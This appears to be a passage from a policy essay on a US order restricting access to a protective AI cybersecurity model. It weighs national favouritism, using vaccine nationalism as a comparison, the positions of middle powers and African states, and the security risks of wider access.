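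Nationality was a crude test if the order's purpose was to keep a dangerous tool from attackers. The order covered a Canadian engineer at Anthropic whom the company had already vetted, but not an American criminal. A defender of the order could argue that many of the most capable hostile hackers work for foreign governments and are beyond the reach of American courts. That concern is a reason to check whom a user works for and whether a court could punish misuse, neither of which nationality reliably shows.

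### How far a state may favour its own people

The government could also have argued that it was entitled to put its own people first. States faced the question of whether to do this when COVID vaccines were scarce. In January 2021 the head of the World Health Organization said that at least 49 richer countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given 25. In March, India restricted exports as infections surged at home. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, and its supplies from India didn't resume until November.

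Most people accept that a government may favour its own citizens to some degree. They pay for it and vote for it, and it would soon lose office if it ignored their safety. But there has to be a limit, because people abroad can be in far greater need. Levin and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (2020) that the disease killed about 0.01% of infected people aged 25 and 4.6% of those aged 75. Leaving aside effects on transmission, a state that vaccinates its own 25-year-olds before 75-year-olds abroad is treating a compatriot's life as worth several hundred foreign ones. It is hard to think of any ordinary duty to compatriots that could justify that ratio.

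*On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (Emanuel et al., 2021) proposes that a government may keep vaccine doses until deaths at home fall to the level of a bad flu season, which society already tolerates without emergency measures, and must then start to share them. The level is debatable, but the idea seems sound, because it lets a state deal with its own emergency first without treating every small domestic benefit as more urgent than deaths abroad. Sharing earlier during the COVID-19 pandemic would have saved many people. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimates that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021.

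A similar limit for protective AI might let a government secure its own hospitals, power and water first, until the danger to them was no greater than that from ordinary accidents and equipment failures. After that, it should make its experts and crews available abroad. The American government's special November arrangement would be easy to defend under this limit because it helps agencies that pay benefits and respond to emergencies.

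The case for putting a country's own people first is weaker for AI models than for vaccines. A vaccine dose sent to Kenya is no longer available in Kansas, but a Kenyan bank can use Mythos without taking it from anyone there. Sharing a model does use some limited computing power and expert staff time. Even so, a government that keeps a model at home usually needs to show that sharing it would be dangerous, rather than simply say that its own people come first.

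The case for sharing is clearest for finished repairs. Withholding a repair for widely used software saves the country nothing and leaves foreigners open to attack. A government might still want to withhold it, because an unrepaired flaw lets its own spies into foreign computers. Preferring to help compatriots doesn't justify that, and it can backfire, as it did when the WannaCry attack used a stolen American tool against hospitals in an allied country. The head of national cybersecurity at Booz Allen, an American contractor that took part in Glasswing, has spoken of ensuring "U.S. advantage against adversaries", according to Anthropic. That is a reasonable aim against a hostile military, but it is no reason to leave a Ghanaian hospital exposed.

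### What middle powers and African analysts want

Countries that depend on American models have drawn different lessons. *Middle powers* are states such as Canada or South Korea, which have some international influence but can't match the United States or China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), published nine days before the order, says that advances in AI are making these states anxious about their cybersecurity, and argues from earlier crises that they are stronger when they work together. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, February 2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which would give a country more control over the AI it uses. One approach is to specialise in a part of the supply chain that others need, such as essential chip equipment, so that the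 country has something to bargain with if a supplier threatens to cut it off.

Most African states have less to bargain with. Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) describes Africa as more exposed to AI's harms, with limited infrastructure and influence. iAfrica reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft policies that treat dependence on American technology companies as a security threat. In the same article, Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance says digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence" from global supply chains. A Zawya article similarly describes the danger for African states as "asymmetric dependence", where one side relies on the other far more than the reverse.

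Abdillahi compares the June order with the American export controls of the 1990s, which treated strong encryption as a weapon. American firms sold deliberately weakened security products abroad, so even friendly countries got worse protection. In her account, the controls collapsed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European states acted together, and businesses wanted to sell. African states benefited from the collapse but had little part in it.

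She considers four responses and finds a drawback in each. African governments could require AI companies to run their models on local computers, but an American order can bind an American company wherever its computers are. They could buy Chinese models, but they would still depend on a foreign supplier. They could build their own capacity, but this might take five to ten years. They could also negotiate as a bloc, which she considers the most urgent response. Negotiation is slow, but it can start now.

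She seems to dismiss Chinese models a little too quickly. A country with two suppliers would still be dependent, but it would lose all access only if both cut it off. A second supplier helps only if the country's hospitals can switch between the two, and it brings security risks of its own. She seems right about negotiation. A bloc could ask for things that the United States could grant without much danger, such as notice before a suspension, an exception for hospitals, and early delivery of repairs.

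Access to protective AI wouldn't be enough without technical assistance. CircleID has published an argument that this assistance should be a shared obligation rather than a form of aid, because a state that can't detect attacks can't stop people from using its networks to attack others. This is a good argument to make to a government that puts its own people first, since attackers can route an attack on Kansas through unprotected computers in Kenya.

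### The security case against wider access

Wider access also gives attackers more places to steal it from. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its login, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

The combined risk is about 39% for 50 organisations, 87% for 200, and nearly 100% for thousands. The risk for a small utility is probably higher than for Microsoft, so adding the organisations that most need help would raise the combined risk faster than these figures suggest.

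A stolen login is much less serious than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can notice strange requests and close the account. 박 reports that the Specialized tier requires background checks, passwords that expire quickly and a limit on the number of users. These requirements reduce the danger, but a small utility would struggle to meet them.

Anthropic said in June that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. This statement deserves some weight even from people who distrust the company's motives, because a company loses sales when it keeps a product from most of its customers. Security is a strong reason not to give everyone direct use of such a model, but a much weaker reason to withhold scans, repairs and trained staff, since sharing these gives attackers far less to steal.

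The case also weakens over time. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. If its June forecast was right, many competitors will have comparable models sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. Denying a hospital access to Mythos will then do little to limit what attackers can use, and a hospital that has received no help by then will have gained nothing from the head start.
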